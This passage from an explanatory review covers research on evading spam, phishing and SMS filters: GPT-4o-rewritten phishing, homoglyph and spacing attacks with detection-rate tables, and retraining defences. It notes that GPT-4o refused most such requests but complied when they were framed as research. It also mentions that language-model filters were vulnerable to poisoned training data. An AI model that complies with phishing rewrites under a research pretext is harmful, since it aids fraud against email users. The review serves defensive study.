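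The second reading is plausible. The generated spam included blatant offers, such as half-price goods with a free phone, while the generated ham was about team outings and project meetings, in a style unlike the Enron mail used to train the filters. Under either reading, GPT-3.5 was not disguising existing spam, so the test measures how well filters classify unfamiliar mail more than how well they detect rewritten spam.

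*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* cites an experiment in which accuracy fell less, from 96% to 78%, on spam written by ChatGPT.

Hotoğlu and colleagues cite tests of naive Bayes by Ozkan and colleagues, which used two of the same email collections. Misspelling or splitting words had a limited effect, while adding or substituting words significantly reduced accuracy. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* found that the language models GPT-2 and BERT worked well as spam filters but were also vulnerable, both to altered spam and to poisoned training data.

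### Phishing emails

Phishing emails try to get passwords, money or personal information, often by imitating a trusted organisation. A rewritten phishing email can resemble legitimate mail more closely than an advertisement can, because real companies also send account notices.

In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested naive Bayes, logistic regression, a support vector machine, Gmail, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint on phishing emails rewritten by GPT-4o. They used 1,200 emails from one collection and 800 from another, and half of each sample was phishing. GPT-4o rewrote the subject and body of the phishing emails but kept the sender. They instructed it to avoid urgency, deadlines, generic greetings and sums of money while asking for the same information as the original.

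In one example, the original email threatens to block an account unless the recipient upgrades it within 24 hours. The rewritten version greets the recipient by name and mentions that an upgrade is available. Afane and colleagues found that words such as "urgent" and "royal family" had made the original emails easy to classify. The rewritten emails used terms that are more common in legitimate mail, such as "membership" and "account update", although some still contained suspicious words such as "login".

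Every detector became less accurate on the rewritten emails, including the language models that Afane and colleagues tried as filters. *Constructing and Benchmarking* (2025) describes the drop for traditional detectors as substantial. GPT-4o had refused most of Josten and Weis's requests, but it complied when Afane and colleagues presented the task as research. A refusal rate measured with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse to help spammers.

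The clean-up experiment in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* also covered a random forest, but not naive Bayes. The researchers trained one forest on ordinary text and another on text with the spelling corrected and run-together words separated. They attacked both by altering characters in the emails, then processed them again before classifying them. The table shows the results for 498 phishing emails.

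| What happened to the email | Ordinary text | Cleaned-up text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed before the attack | 81 | 182 |
| Still caught under attack | 166 | 135 |
| Evaded the forest, then caught after processing | 39 | 158 |
| Evaded the forest and still missed after processing | 212 | 23 |

After the clean-up, most of the emails that had evaded the forest were caught, but the forest trained on cleaned-up text missed more than twice as many emails before the attack as the forest trained on ordinary text. Assuming that processing would not have changed the other verdicts, the forest trained on cleaned-up text caught 293 of the 498 emails (59%), while the other forest caught 205 (41%).

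These attacks left misspellings that a program could correct. A fluent rewrite contains few misspellings, so spelling correction has little to fix. The researchers also tested emails written by ChatGPT and Llama and described their own models as resilient, but spelling correction is unlikely to explain that result.

The collections may also have made phishing easier to recognise. All the legitimate mail came from Enron between 1997 and 2002, while the phishing emails dated from 2005 to 2024. A classifier could therefore do well partly by learning to tell one company's mail from everything else.

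### Text messages

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, from September 2026, tested three spam-filtering phone apps with messages sent from a newly registered SIM card, so the apps could not rely on the sender's reputation. The researchers also trained their own classifiers, including a random forest and LightGBM, a program for boosting decision trees.

The table shows the share of spam that each filter caught. The homoglyph attack replaces letters with ones from other alphabets that look the same. The researchers confirmed that these letters arrive intact on Android phones and iPhones.

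| Filter | Unaltered | Words replaced with similar ones | Spaces inserted | Homoglyphs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mezo (app) | 89.6% | 72.5% | 47.3% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield (app) | 78.5% | 68.6% | 51.4% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS (app) | 79.3% | 72.2% | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Random forest | 61.7% | 13.5% | 12.8% | 7.1% |
| LightGBM | 62.8% | 9.7% | 9.9% | 6.6% |
| BERT | 99.0% | 97.2% | 94.1% | 41.3% |

None of these attacks used a language model to rewrite the whole message. The closest attack replaced common spam words with similar ones. It hardly affected BERT, which uses context, and moderately affected the apps. The two tree ensembles lost most of their ability to catch spam, probably because they had learned individual words and treated the replacements as unrelated. Invisible characters reduced the random forest to the same 7.1% as homoglyphs, which suggests that both methods make the spam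 words unrecognisable to it.

Three general text-filtering services on the web did badly even on unaltered messages. SpamHunter caught 14.6% of the spam and OOPSpam 31.3%. Plino caught 83.4% but blocked 65% of the legitimate messages.

The SIM card had no history, and the test did not measure the filtering that phone companies do before delivery, so the results show how well the apps judge content. Bulk spammers would also have to get past checks on the sender and message volume.

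### Retraining on rewritten messages

Lowd and Meek's filters recovered from good-word attacks after training on padded spam. Afane and colleagues tried a similar approach for phishing, using GPT-4 and Llama 3 to rewrite phishing emails and write new ones. They added these emails to one of their collections and retrained naive Bayes, logistic regression and the support vector machine on the expanded collection. They present this as an effective way to improve detection. The 2025 and 2026 studies of email and text messages described here did not retrain naive Bayes or decision trees on rewritten spam.

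The text-message study retrained BERT on spam altered by character and word attacks. Retraining raised the share of homoglyph spam it caught from 41.3% to 99.5%, and the share of legitimate messages it blocked from 0.3% to 0.8%. When the altered training examples included only inserted letters and invisible characters, BERT caught 79.7% of the homoglyph spam. A filter trained on one language model's rewrites may likewise be weaker against those from a different model or prompt.

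Naive Bayes also has difficulty because a good rewrite may share nearly all its words with legitimate mail. Suppose the three-word filter trains on rewritten spam whose only known word is "invoice". After 19 such messages, the word's weight rises from −1.39 to just above zero, so the filter blocks the next one at a threshold of 0. It also blocks any legitimate message whose only known word is "invoice". Training on padded spam had the same side effect in 2004.

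Real messages give the learner more than three words to use. Josten and Weis's prompt preserved the links, and their rewritten messages kept the original headers in the more realistic of the two tests. If a campaign reuses the same web domain or sending software, the filter can learn to treat those tokens as signs of spam without changing the weights of ordinary words much. The spammer then has to replace the domain and the software as well as rewrite the text.
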